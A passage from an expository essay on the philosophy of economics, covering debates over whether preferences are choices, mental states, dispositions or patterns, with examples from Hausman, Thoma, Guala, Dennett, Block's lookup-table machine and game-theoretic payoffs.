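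They also accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing evidence with content, as if an archaeologist's theory were about pots and pans. A defender can reply with the example of the mug and the pen. Archaeologists want to know how people lived, but an economist studying demand may have no interest in feelings of loss. If two theories imply the same purchases at every possible set of prices, she can use either. This shows that the difference between the theories may not matter for her purposes, but not that they mean the same thing. The difference could matter later if she wanted to explain a new kind of behavior or decide whether someone had made a mistake.

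The third error is to infer that something does not exist because nobody can observe it. This is the weakest of the four charges. Dietrich and List present the inference as only one way someone might arrive at Gul and Pesendorfer's view of content. They also say that Gul and Pesendorfer probably would not deny that people have mental states in everyday life. A defender can therefore accept that the customer has feelings and intentions, and maintain only that economic theories are not about them.

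Finally, Dietrich and List object to treating maximization as a dogma. Kant believed that space had to be Euclidean, but Einstein's general theory of relativity showed that it didn't have to be. Whether people maximize anything is likewise a question for research. Herbert Simon proposed that people often settle for an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that they use simple rules of thumb. Economists disagree about how well these theories explain behavior, but they cannot dismiss them just because they don't describe people as maximizing something.

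A defender might say that maximization is only a format for describing choices. Suppose someone views apartments in a fixed order and rents the first one that costs less than $1,500 a month. We could assign a positive utility to every apartment below this price, higher for those she sees earlier, and zero to the rest. Whenever there is an apartment she would accept, she rents the one with the highest utility. This defense keeps the format but gives up the idea that maximization describes how people choose. She never compared two apartments, and their utilities would change if she viewed them in a different order.

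### True utility and welfare

Economists also use preferences to judge policies. On the standard view, a change is an improvement if someone would choose its result over what she has and nobody would choose to avoid it. Some behavioral economists want to judge policies by "true utility" instead, meaning how well off people really are or feel. Jonathan Gruber and Kőszegi, for example, studied a model of addiction in which people's preferences are inconsistent over time. They concluded that a benevolent planner would want to intervene even though the addicts in the model harm nobody else.

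Gul and Pesendorfer reply that the economist's notion of welfare is a definition, not a theory about happiness, so evidence that a smoker is unhappy cannot refute it. Someone could replace the definition, but Gul and Pesendorfer think neuroeconomists have not offered a workable alternative.

Camerer compares the standard approach to an ostrich with its head in the sand, because it assumes that mistaken choices never happen. He wants economists to list cases in which choices are clearly mistakes, preferably judged by the person's own other choices, and then look for acceptable ways to prevent them. The tourist in London is a good candidate, since nearly everything else she does suggests that she wants to avoid being hit by a car. Camerer also notes that societies already restrict some choices without a consistent theory of when people choose badly. In most American states, for example, people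 can consent to sex at around 16 but cannot buy a beer until 21.

More recent work suggests that neither choices nor reported feelings are enough on their own to measure welfare. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) consider cases in which choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone who gives $5 to a collector at her door may prefer giving to refusing, and still wish that the collector had not come. They redefine each option by the sensations it produces, and combine data on choices with people's reports of their well-being. In classic experiments on social preferences, they found that methods using only choices mismeasured welfare, because people's preferences depended on which options they had. But self-reported happiness and satisfaction also missed some of what mattered to welfare.

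In *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli is skeptical of attempts to identify a person's true utility. Economists infer utility from choices, while other researchers use the word for the quality of experiences or for a quantity that the brain computes. He argues that these notions raise different problems of definition and measurement, and that decision theorists have no good reason to replace theirs with a psychological or neural one. His argument supports Gul and Pesendorfer's position on welfare, but not their claim that economics has nothing to do with mental states. A smoker could have a real preference for cigarettes even if no single quantity in her choices, feelings or brain deserved to be called her true utility.

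### Looking for values in the brain

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad provided some of the best-known evidence that the brain computes something like utility. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), they offered monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chose one drop of juice A about as often as three drops of juice B, they inferred that one drop of A was worth three drops of B to that monkey. They compared these values with the activity of 931 neurons they recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys.

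Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose. A third group responded to the type of juice chosen, whatever its amount. The neurons that tracked value did so whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. This suggested that they represented the value of the juice and not the attractiveness of a particular movement.

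Such results seem to favor the explicit-representation reading, on which an agent stores utilities and computes with them. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value, but doubt that the brain normally represents value on a single scale and uses it to choose. The experimenters calculated the values from the monkeys' choices, so the values were bound to correlate with many other things that affect choice. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to value might instead respond to attention, since the monkey might attend more closely to juices it tends to choose.

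Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do in each situation. Suppose a monkey has learned through rewards to look toward the grape juice whenever it sees one drop of grape and two drops of apple. It would have learned this without assigning a number to either juice. We could still fit a utility function to its choices if they were consistent enough. The recordings do not settle which account is correct, because they show that neural activity correlates with value but not that the monkey chooses by comparing values.

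Gul and Pesendorfer can remain neutral in this dispute, because a model that only summarizes the monkey's choices is equally accurate on both accounts. But if Hayden and Niv are right, the explicit-representation reading is false of most choices, even when they fit a utility function perfectly.

### Minds and brains

Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to replace their theories with descriptions of brain processes. Some radical neuroeconomists argue that because physical facts determine all the facts about people, the best explanation of what people do must be physical. Dietrich and List accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the relationship between mental and physical states is too complex for explanations of one kind to replace the other. Two people who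 both want coffee may have very different patterns of neural activity, and a description of either pattern would leave out what they have in common.

Their example is a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. In principle, we could trace the signals from its nose through its brain to its muscles, but it is far easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. From this explanation, we can also predict that the cat would go to the living room if it smelled food there instead. To predict this from neurons, we would have to work through an enormous amount of detail again. Similarly, someone whose computer crashes after she installs a program should look for an error in the software before studying how electrons move in the chips.

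This argument against reducing minds to brains relies on explanations in terms of beliefs and desires being useful. Dietrich and List therefore think that Gul and Pesendorfer draw the wrong conclusion from a sound objection. Gul and Pesendorfer often equate the mental with the neural, so they present their argument as a case for mindless economics when it is at best a case for a "brainless economics". Dietrich and List accept brain scans as evidence when these help to decide between rival theories of how people choose, and reject only the idea that the theories themselves must be about neurons.

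The distinction also limits what Hayden and Niv's argument can show. Even if no neuron carries the value of grape juice, a mentalist can still explain a monkey's choice by its preference for grape juice, just as we can explain the cat's behavior without finding a neuron for wanting food. But the mentalist has to say what makes it true that the monkey has this preference, if neither its choices alone nor a number in its brain makes it true.

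## Preference as a state of the agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that in economics, a person's preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. He thinks economists already rely on this concept when they explain and predict choices, even if some define preferences differently.

### Hausman's account

Hausman treats an evaluation as a ranking that influences what someone chooses. It is comparative because the person ranks one option against another, whereas she can want both coffee and tea without ranking them. An evaluation is also subjective because she ranks the options as she understands them. If she thinks the decaf in front of her is ordinary coffee, her preference for drinking it is a preference for ordinary coffee.

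"Total" means that the ranking reflects everything that affects the agent's choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. In ordinary speech, someone might say that she would prefer to stay home but has promised to go to a party. On Hausman's account, the promise counts toward the ranking, so if she decides to go, she prefers going. A total ranking doesn't have to be careful or well informed, and it can be based on a whim and change when she thinks again.

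Hausman derives these features from the axioms of ordinal utility theory. Besides completeness and transitivity, he lists three assumptions that economists make but seldom state as axioms:

- Context independence: whether someone prefers A to B does not depend on the setting or on what else is available.
- Stability: her preferences stay much the same over the period the economist is studying.
- Choice determination: she never takes one option when she knows that she could have another that she prefers.

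Real preferences can violate any of these axioms, but Hausman argues that a preference must at least be the kind of thing that could satisfy them. Only a ranking could be complete and transitive, so preferences are comparative. Preferences could determine people's choices only if they moved people to act and took account of everything else that influences those choices. If someone's moral commitments lay outside her preferences, they might lead her to take an option she did not prefer. Her choice also depends on which options she thinks she has, so her preferences must rank the options as she sees them.

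Context independence also limits what an agent can have preferences about. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he ate at dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit, so strictly speaking he has no context-independent preference about scoops. Instead, he ranks complete states of the world, such as two that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Hausman calls this an idealization, since nobody could rank all such states.

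The derivation supports "total" and "comparative" better than it supports "evaluation". A ranking that moves someone to act and leaves nothing out might be a judgment about what is best, or it might be a collection of habits and gut reactions.

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) objected to this part of Hausman's account because he took it to commit economists to a theory of how preferences form, in which people arrive at a total ranking by weighing many partial ones. Hausman had given some support to this reading by writing that a complete and transitive ranking would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Angner replied that economists do not describe any such process, that leading postwar theorists refused on principle to say where preferences come from, and that cognitive science gives strong reason to doubt that people form preferences this way. He concluded that economics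 does not need an explicit definition of preference, although he thought Hausman had produced a useful model of the theory.

Hausman answers that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything, so economists need no theory of how people form one. The axioms are reasonable approximations in limited settings, as when someone compares the few cars left on her shortlist. He accepts that many postwar economists wanted to keep psychology out of economics, but thinks they misdescribed their own practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earlier economists Hicks and Allen still thought of preferences as mental evaluations after removing measurable utility from demand theory.

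This reply answers the charge that Hausman's theory requires too much thinking, but it also makes the theory less distinctive. If an evaluation is just a ranking that influences choice, however it came about, then calling a preference an evaluation adds little about the mind. Hausman can still defend the need for a definition, because without one it is easy to confuse preference with self-interest. For example, someone may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while being sure that the result won't affect her own interests.

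### From economic theory to real states

Dietrich and List try to establish that preferences are real without first defining them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions posit relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. A normal science provisionally accepts that whatever its best theories posit is real, unless it has independent reasons to doubt those theories.
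3. Economics is a normal science.

They conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. This follows from their premises, so a critic has to reject a premise.

Whether economic theories posit preferences depends on what "posit" means. Dietrich and List use it in a technical sense: a theory posits, or is committed to, whatever appears in all its admissible models. A model is an interpretation that makes the theory true, and an admissible model is one that fits what the theory's users have in mind. In this sense, arithmetic is committed to numbers, and nearly every theory in microeconomics is committed to a preference relation or a utility function.

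But economists often give these theories only an as-if reading. In Milton Friedman's example, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he were solving the equations for the paths of the balls. The theory contains the equations, but its users don't have to believe that the player solves them. Similarly, an economist can admit an interpretation on which the preference relation is only an index of what a consumer would choose. Every admissible model then contains the relation, but some contain no state that causes her choices. So an as-if theory posits preferences in the technical sense without positing anything that a mentalist would call a preference.

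Dietrich and List reply that this treats part of a theory as a convenient fiction, and that scientists don't treat quarks or electrons that way. But physicists do treat water as continuous in fluid dynamics, although they know it consists of molecules. To decide whether preferences are more like electrons or like continuous water, we need to know whether the theory is supposed to describe how people choose.

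Dietrich and List adopt the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between paramorphic models, which get behavior right but not the process behind it, and homeomorphic models, which get both right. Wakker thinks prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, is meant to be homeomorphic. In that theory, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's, people give more weight to losses from a reference point than to gains. If prospect theory is our best theory of risky choice, the argument gives us a reason to believe that people really do this. The argument is much weaker for a model of household demand that economists value only because it forecasts sales.

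The premise about what sciences accept can also be disputed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that someone can accept a theory while believing only what it implies about observable things. Dietrich and List reject this view as contrary to normal scientific practice. They also allow that a theory can simplify what it describes, as a physicist's model of a planet does, so violations of the axioms do not show that preferences are unreal. But if a theory of simple rules of thumb explained people's choices better than any theory with preferences in it, then by Dietrich and List's own premise, economists should believe in the rules.

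Few economists would deny that economics is a normal science. Gul and Pesendorfer could agree and add that its best theories are about choices, so the dispute is again about what those theories posit.

### Functionalism and Clarke's objection

Even if something real corresponds to the preference relation, Dietrich and List still have to show that it is a mental state. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a state is a preference because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. The role of beliefs is to represent the world to an agent, and the role of preferences is to motivate the agent to act. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state, which leaves open whether mental states must also have something else, such as a conscious feel.

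*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (Clarke 2020) gives an example of a functionalist hypothesis. Eve has utility 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. She can have either song for certain or take one of two gambles on the card. The table gives the expected utility of each option for Eve as she is, if she learns that 70% of the cards are diamonds, and if her utilities for the two songs are swapped.

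| Option | Eve now | 70% diamonds | Tastes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosmith for certain | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Beyoncé if a diamond, otherwise Aerosmith | 95 | 86 | 85 |
| Aerosmith if a diamond, otherwise Beyoncé | 85 | 94 | 95 |
| Beyoncé for certain | 80 | 80 | 100 |

According to the hypothesis, some physical features of Eve play the roles of these utilities and probabilities. They lead her to choose the option with the highest expected utility. They might also change when she makes friends with Beyoncé fans or counts the cards, and they might make her smile when her favorite comes on. The hypothesis leaves open where in her brain these features are.

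Clarke argues that such hypotheses may amount to little more than the claim that certain circumstances lead to certain choices. Suppose a theory describes how Eve's circumstances determine her utilities and probabilities, and how those determine her choices. Her circumstances can affect her choices only through her physical states. We can therefore group all the states that result from circumstances in which the theory assigns Aerosmith a utility of 100, and label that group "utility 100". We can do the same for every other value. If the theory predicts her choices correctly, the labeled groups will play exactly the roles it assigns to utilities and probabilities.

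So a functionalist who wants to say more than a behaviorist has to claim that these collections are genuine variables. "Solid", "liquid" and "gas" are values of such a variable, but "red solid or blue liquid" and "blue solid or red liquid" are not. A functionalist could require the states in a collection to lie in the same part of the brain. That would exclude arbitrary collections, but it would rely on guesses about the brain, which functionalists wanted to avoid.

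Clarke is more attracted to the requirement that a genuine variable could have had a different value. He thinks this also commits functionalists to the risky claim that people's choices are extremely malleable. Some intervention would have to be able, at least in principle, to make a voter rank a centrist first, a neo-Nazi second, then a liberal, a Stalinist and a Green, and a social democrat last.

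This second worry seems exaggerated. A variable must be able to take some other values, but not every value we can write down. We can turn a thermostat from 20 degrees to 18 but not to 5,000, and its setting is still a variable. The first argument is harder to answer. It shows that calling preferences "functional states" separates a mentalist from a behaviorist only if the mentalist also says which states count, though it doesn't refute functionalism.

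### Coffee one day and tea the next

Another objection concerns what preferences are about. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain why. Thoma likes the taste of coffee better, but on the second day she had an important meeting and thought tea would make her less nervous.

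Someone who chooses coffee on some mornings and tea on others need not be indifferent between them. She might have made the same choices even if her flatmate had misplaced the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. A decision theorist then cannot describe her options simply as "coffee" and "tea", because she would strictly prefer each to the other. The theorist has to use more detailed options, such as "tea on the morning of an important meeting". To fit her choices on other days, the options may also have to include how much coffee is left, whether she is late and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

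Thoma points out that people ordinarily explain a choice by a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm, not by attitudes to such detailed options. If preferences are meant to be mental states because they play the role of desires, the preferences in economic models do not qualify. She also doubts that people usually form a further attitude to the whole detailed option before they choose. She concludes that economists should treat preferences as descriptions of choices and use them as clues to the simpler desires behind those choices. Clarke had already argued in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016) that economists can treat preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the rest of positivism.

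Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than desires. An economist who watches Thoma for weeks and takes her meetings into account will still be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat. Context independence is an idealization on either reading, so it does not favor the behaviorist. This is a fair answer to the complaint about detail, but it does not show that anyone has the detailed attitudes.

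Beck denies that a mentalist needs them. Functionalists can use economic theory, instead of everyday psychology, to specify the role that a preference plays. The preference can then be the whole mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. She doesn't have to be aware of all of it, and parts of it can stay inactive on a day without meetings.

Thoma anticipated this move and thinks it explains nothing, because it amounts to saying that someone chose coffee because of whatever made her choose it. Beck agrees that it is a shallow explanation of a single choice, but argues that economists mostly explain large sets of choices. Suppose an economist sees her only on days without meetings and concludes that coffee always has the higher utility. This function fits everything he has seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because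 it implies that the mechanism doesn't respond to meetings. Assigning a utility function therefore gives some information about what causes her choices, even if it leaves out the details.

But a behaviorist who counts dispositions as well as past choices, as she had to with the rice and beans, can also say that the economist is wrong about what Thoma would drink before a meeting. The behaviorist and Beck would disagree only about whether "preference" refers to the disposition or to the mechanism that causes it.

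Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, thinks we should not be content to describe people separately with decision theory and everyday psychology. Both try to represent the states that lead us to act, and if we could not explain the concepts of one in terms of the other, we would have two rival systems for predicting the same actions.

### Dispositions and patterns

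In *Preferences*, Guala (2019) rejects both the behaviorist and the mentalist reading. He thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. Calling salt soluble means that something about it makes it dissolve in water, without specifying what. Likewise, a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. Guala argues that because the conditions include beliefs, a behaviorist cannot define preferences by observable behavior alone.

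Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Guala imagines Tony, who once got sick from a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against pepperoni, and by the third time avoiding it had become a habit. It is still correct to say he had the same preference each time.

In some cases the mechanism isn't psychological. Someone choosing between cars X, Y and Z might compare them two at a time and take whichever is better on most of three criteria:

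- comfort: X, then Y, then Z
- speed: Z, then X, then Y
- price: Y, then Z, then X

A mental shortcut can lead a buyer to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A three-member hiring committee can produce the same kind of cycle if each member ranks the candidates differently and they vote on two at a time. Changing the voting rules could help the committee, but teaching its members to think harder about each candidate might not, because the cycle comes from the rules.

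Economists and biologists also apply choice theory to animals. Mice that have to work for different kinds of water show regular demand curves, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Guala sums up his view as "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". A functionalist could say that all of these agents have mental states in the broad sense she gives the term. Guala replies that this would matter to scientists only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees, and he doubts that any will do so. Hausman accepts the point and now presents his own account as covering only human preferences.

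The philosopher Daniel Dennett held another intermediate view, based on how we predict behavior. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but it is usually easiest to take what he called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will make a sensible move. For Dennett, an agent whose behavior we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, though each of them need not correspond to a separate item inside the agent.

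Dennett explained how such states could be real by comparing them to patterns in data. A pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description contains some errors. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as the broker placed an order for 500 shares. If they knew only physics, they would not see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market.

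Like a behaviorist, Dennett looked for preferences in what agents do and would do. But he did not try to define each preference separately in terms of behavior, because what someone does depends on all her beliefs and desires together. He also accepted that two sets of beliefs and desires might fit an agent equally well, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. Philosophers have since applied views of this kind to chatbots.

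### A machine with a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything its partner has said so far. He argued that its answers would show only the intelligence of the people who wrote them. We can build a small version of this machine to copy Eve's choices. Her four options make 11 menus of at least two options, so a table with 11 lines can store her choice from each. To copy her in all three situations described earlier, the machine needs 33 lines and a record of which situation it is in.

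For a behaviorist, the machine prefers Aerosmith to Beyoncé, just as Eve does, because it would make the same choices. Thoma's interpretation implies the same. The machine also has preferences on Guala's account, because its record of the situation can stand in for beliefs, just as a hiring committee's file of résumés can, and an engineer could explain how the machine works. Angner's account could let economists apply their theory to the machine without settling what its preferences really are.

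The pattern in the machine's choices also counts as real by Dennett's criterion, even though no part of the machine contains a ranking. A ranking of four options is enough to predict all 11 choices it makes in a given situation. With 20 options, a ranking of 20 items would replace a table of more than a million lines.

On Hausman's account the machine has no preferences, even if we ignore his restriction to human beings. No ranking influences its choices, because each entry in its table works independently of the others. If someone changed the entry to Beyoncé for the menu that offers only the two songs for certain, the machine would still choose Aerosmith over Beyoncé whenever one of the gambles was also available. The explicit-representation reading excludes the machine too, since the table stores choices, not utilities.

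Functionalists could disagree about whether the machine has utilities. If any collection of states can count as a utility, as in Clarke's argument, it does. The machine also meets Beck's condition, because its table is a mechanism that can produce the whole set of choices. A stricter functionalist might require a single state that affects all the choices together. Swapping Eve's utilities for the two songs reverses all 11 of her choices, but reversing the machine's choices would require rewriting every line of its 11-line table.

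But the larger machine has a record of its situation, and changing this record from "now" to "tastes swapped" also reverses all 11 choices at once. The record plays part of the role of a utility function, although the machine still looks up every answer. The more situations in which the machine copies Eve, the harder it is for a functionalist to deny that it has preferences.

Dietrich and List's argument concerns what we have reason to believe, so its result depends on what we know about the machine. Someone who had seen only its choices could reasonably believe it had preferences. If she then opened it and found the table, she would have a better theory of how it works, one without a ranking, which she could not have reached from the choices alone.

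A table like this is practical only when there are few options. With 300 options, there would be more menus than atoms in the observable universe. An agent that chooses consistently from that many menus must therefore have a more compact way to choose. It might have a ranking, a set of stored utilities or a simple rule such as taking the cheapest option, and its choices alone might not show which.

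## Two arguments that preferences cannot be choices

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. If a preference is just what someone chooses when other options are available, Sam has revealed a preference for eating the wasabi over leaving it. Anyone who used that preference to predict his next meal would probably be wrong.

Two arguments have led most philosophers of economics to reject the behaviorist reading. One is about the role of beliefs in choice, which Beck illustrates with this case, taken from Thoma. The other is that preferences could not explain choices if they were themselves choices.

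### The argument from belief

We can state the argument in three premises:

1. Someone can keep the same preference while her beliefs about her options change.
2. Such a change of belief can change what she chooses.
3. If her preference were only a pattern in her choices, it could not stay the same while the pattern changed.

Sam disliked wasabi all along and was mistaken only about what was in the bowl, so a preference is more than a pattern in choices.

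People with opposite preferences can also make the same choice. In one of Guala's examples, two men go to Pizza Bella Napoli. One prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. The other prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Someone who saw only where they ate could not tell that their preferences differ.

This problem was easy to overlook in demand theory, where the behaviorist reading began. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about the goods on offer, so the models don't have to represent beliefs. Many other economic models contain one function for an agent's utilities and another for her degrees of belief, and neither alone determines her choices.

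A behaviorist might try to define beliefs by choices too, for example by the bets someone accepts. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if there is a drought and one that pays $2 if there isn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the chance of a drought is two in three. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought, because her crops will have failed, she must think the chance is only one in two. Her bets fit both descriptions, and Savage's theorem gives a single answer only because it assumes that an outcome is equally valuable in every state of the world. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* examines this problem, known as state-dependent utility, and concludes that any complete solution requires preferences that extend beyond choices.

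### Preferences over outcomes nobody can choose

In game theory, what happens to each player depends on what the others do. To describe a game, a theorist assigns each player a utility, called a payoff, for every possible outcome, including outcomes the player cannot bring about alone. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should not try to avoid subjective states, and that attempts to apply revealed preference to games show why especially clearly.

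*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) retells a later example of Hausman's. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she decides whether to accept. Darcy's payoff is 3 if she accepts, 2 if he never asks and 1 if she refuses. Elizabeth would refuse, so if Darcy knows this, he doesn't propose. His decision doesn't show whether he would rather have her accept or refuse. Offering him a choice between the two wouldn't show this either, because the choice is Elizabeth's, and an acceptance that Darcy could pick for himself would be a different outcome.

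A behaviorist could reply that Darcy's other choices reveal his preference. With these payoffs, he would propose whenever he thought the chance of acceptance was above 50%. If he waited to propose until a day when she seemed more likely to accept, that choice would suggest that he wanted her to accept. But we could interpret it this way only if we knew how likely he thought she was to accept on each day. The behaviorist must therefore answer the argument from belief before answering the objection about games.

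Choices in a game can also be misleading about preferences. In a game Lehtinen constructs, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes.

| Path | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 2 | 4 |
| Left, then D | 0 | 3 |
| Right, then B | 3 | 2 |
| Right, then C | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 likes B best, but if he goes right, player 2 will pick C. So he goes left, and she picks A. If we inferred his preferences from the outcome he reached, we would wrongly conclude that he prefers A to B.

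The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends the behaviorist reading, defines payoffs by choices that players would make outside the game. His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose "Dove" or "Hawk" without knowing the other's choice. Adam's payoffs are:

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3 | 1 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4 | 2 |

According to Binmore, when Eve plays Dove, we assign Adam a payoff of 4 for Hawk and 3 for Dove because we are told that he would play Hawk if he knew she had played Dove. He would also play Hawk if he knew she had played Hawk. So if he is consistent, he will play Hawk even without knowing what she does.

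Lehtinen accepts that hypothetical choices can define payoffs, but denies that they settle how Adam will play. In the game, Adam chooses between two gambles on what Eve will do. If p is the probability that she plays Dove, his expected utility is 2 + 2p from Hawk and 1 + 2p from Dove. Hawk is better whatever p is, but to conclude that Adam will play it, we have to assume that he maximizes expected utility, or at least avoids strategies that are worse whatever Eve does. Playing Dove would be irrational but not impossible. Lehtinen also points out that nobody can observe hypothetical choices, so defining payoffs this way gives up much of what made revealed preference attractive to economists who distrusted unobservable states.

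The same difficulty comes up outside game theory. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that someone may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, although he cannot choose this. Hausman gives the example of a voter, who chooses how to mark her ballot but doesn't choose the winner. She marks it as she does because of who she wants to win. Her past votes help predict how she will vote on new candidates only if they are evidence of what she wants from candidates.

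### Thoma's limited mentalism

Thoma thinks that a behaviorist can concede the point about belief and keep the behavioral reading of preference. Her reason is that people choose out of habit, impulse or a sense of obligation, or after long deliberation. If decision theory makes no claims about motives, it can apply to all of these choices, and to those of animals, as long as they are consistent. She does not defend the old doctrine that minds are nothing but behavior.

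But she accepts that a theorist has to describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, whenever someone learned something new, the resulting change in her choices would look like an inconsistency. Beck quotes the two conditions that Thoma places on these descriptions. In slightly simpler terms, they are:

- The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of her actions, provided that those beliefs are consistent with each other.
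- The description must include any feature the agent perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream. If he finds out what is in the bowl and refuses a second spoonful, he is refusing wasabi, which is a different option, so his choices are consistent. Neither choice reveals a liking for wasabi. The description of an option can leave out the color of the bowl if the color never affects what he eats. A preference is still a choice, but between options as the agent sees them. Thoma considers this view only a limited form of mentalism, because it attributes beliefs to Sam but no desires or other motives.

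Hausman objects that we could then no longer say that the two men at Pizza Bella Napoli made the same choice, because one chose it over Vesuvio and the other chose it believing he could not eat at Vesuvio. Nobody could tell from watching them which choice either man had made. He also argues that we need to know something about people's preferences, in the mentalist sense, to work out what they believe. If the second man walks past Vesuvio without trying the door, we can infer that he thinks it is closed only if we assume he would rather eat there.

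Thoma could answer, as Hausman acknowledges, that economists don't need their own account of how we know what people believe. An economist could ask the man whether he thought Vesuvio was open. But she would then be using his answer as evidence, contrary to the claim that economists should rely only on choices.

Another of Hausman's objections concerns options that someone has never had to choose between. Thoma allows preferences to be hypothetical choices, but Hausman says that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. If we say that someone would choose toast over bran flakes, we attribute to her a present disposition to choose toast if she believed both were available. Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference. This inference seems hasty, because Thoma can agree that the person has the disposition without saying anything about what gives rise to it. Functionalists disagreed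 about whether such a disposition is enough for a mental state when they considered the machine with a lookup table.

Beck objects to the second condition. He asks why a theorist should include exactly those features that would change the agent's choice. The obvious explanation is that her preferences respond to these features. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has proposed that theorists decide what to include by asking which features an agent's preferences respond to. Beck argues that Thoma's condition picks out the same features, so she has not found a way to describe options without using information about motives.

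Beck is right that the two proposals would lead a theorist to look for the same information. But Thoma could get it without a theory of Sam's motives, by relabeling the bowl and seeing whether he still eats from it. The objection is more serious when nobody has done the experiment. Thoma's condition requires us to include a feature if it would affect Sam's choice, but provides no way to tell in advance whether it would.

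Both sides have made concessions in this exchange. Thoma has accepted that economists need to attribute beliefs to people, which Samuelson's program was supposed to make unnecessary. Hausman concedes that his account, which he limits to human beings, is less general than hers. Beck rejects the behaviorist reading but thinks economists can keep using revealed preference methods if they combine them with other kinds of evidence.

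### The argument from causation

Suppose someone orders falafel, and we explain this by saying she preferred the vegetarian option. If her preference is just her choice, our explanation is that she chose the vegetarian option because she chose it. Nothing can cause itself, so preferences in this sense cannot cause choices, yet economists often cite preferences as causes.

Binmore accepts the conclusion. He uses the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the claim that someone chooses one option over another because its utility is higher. On his view, we assign the option a higher utility because she chooses it. He can still use utilities to predict what she will do, but not to explain why she does it.

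*A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) instead rejects the argument's view of explanation. Unificationists hold that we can explain something by showing that it fits a pattern that also covers many other things. Suppose the diner orders falafel on Monday, lentil soup on Tuesday and an omelet on Wednesday, although there is meat on the menu each day. A single ranking with meat at the bottom covers all three orders. Citing this ranking to explain Monday's order is not circular in the way that citing Monday's order itself would be, because the ranking also covers the other two orders.

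Thoma, who is sympathetic to this idea, calls it a thin kind of explanation. She quotes the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England does explain the terrain, although cartographers construct it only from the terrain. But a map shows how the rivers and hills fit together, not how they formed. Similarly, the ranking doesn't show the diner's reasons, because it would be the same whether the diner objected to killing animals or disliked the taste of meat.

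Beck objects mainly to attempts to show that preferences can be causes even on the behaviorist reading. One such attempt, which he finds in Vredenburgh's work and elsewhere, assumes that one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first alone. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea. As the independence axiom requires, she also chooses a ticket that gets her coffee if a coin lands heads over one that gets her tea if it lands heads. If preferences are choices, her preference for coffee can cause her preference for the coffee ticket only if the first choice causes the second.

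To test this, we would have to change the first choice and nothing else, perhaps by guiding her hand to the tea. She would presumably still choose the coffee ticket, because we would not have changed whatever made her want coffee. If we made her dislike coffee instead, both choices would change, but only because we had changed something that underlies both. A behaviorist could insist that changing a choice always means changing what underlies it. Beck would then ask how that position differs from functionalism.

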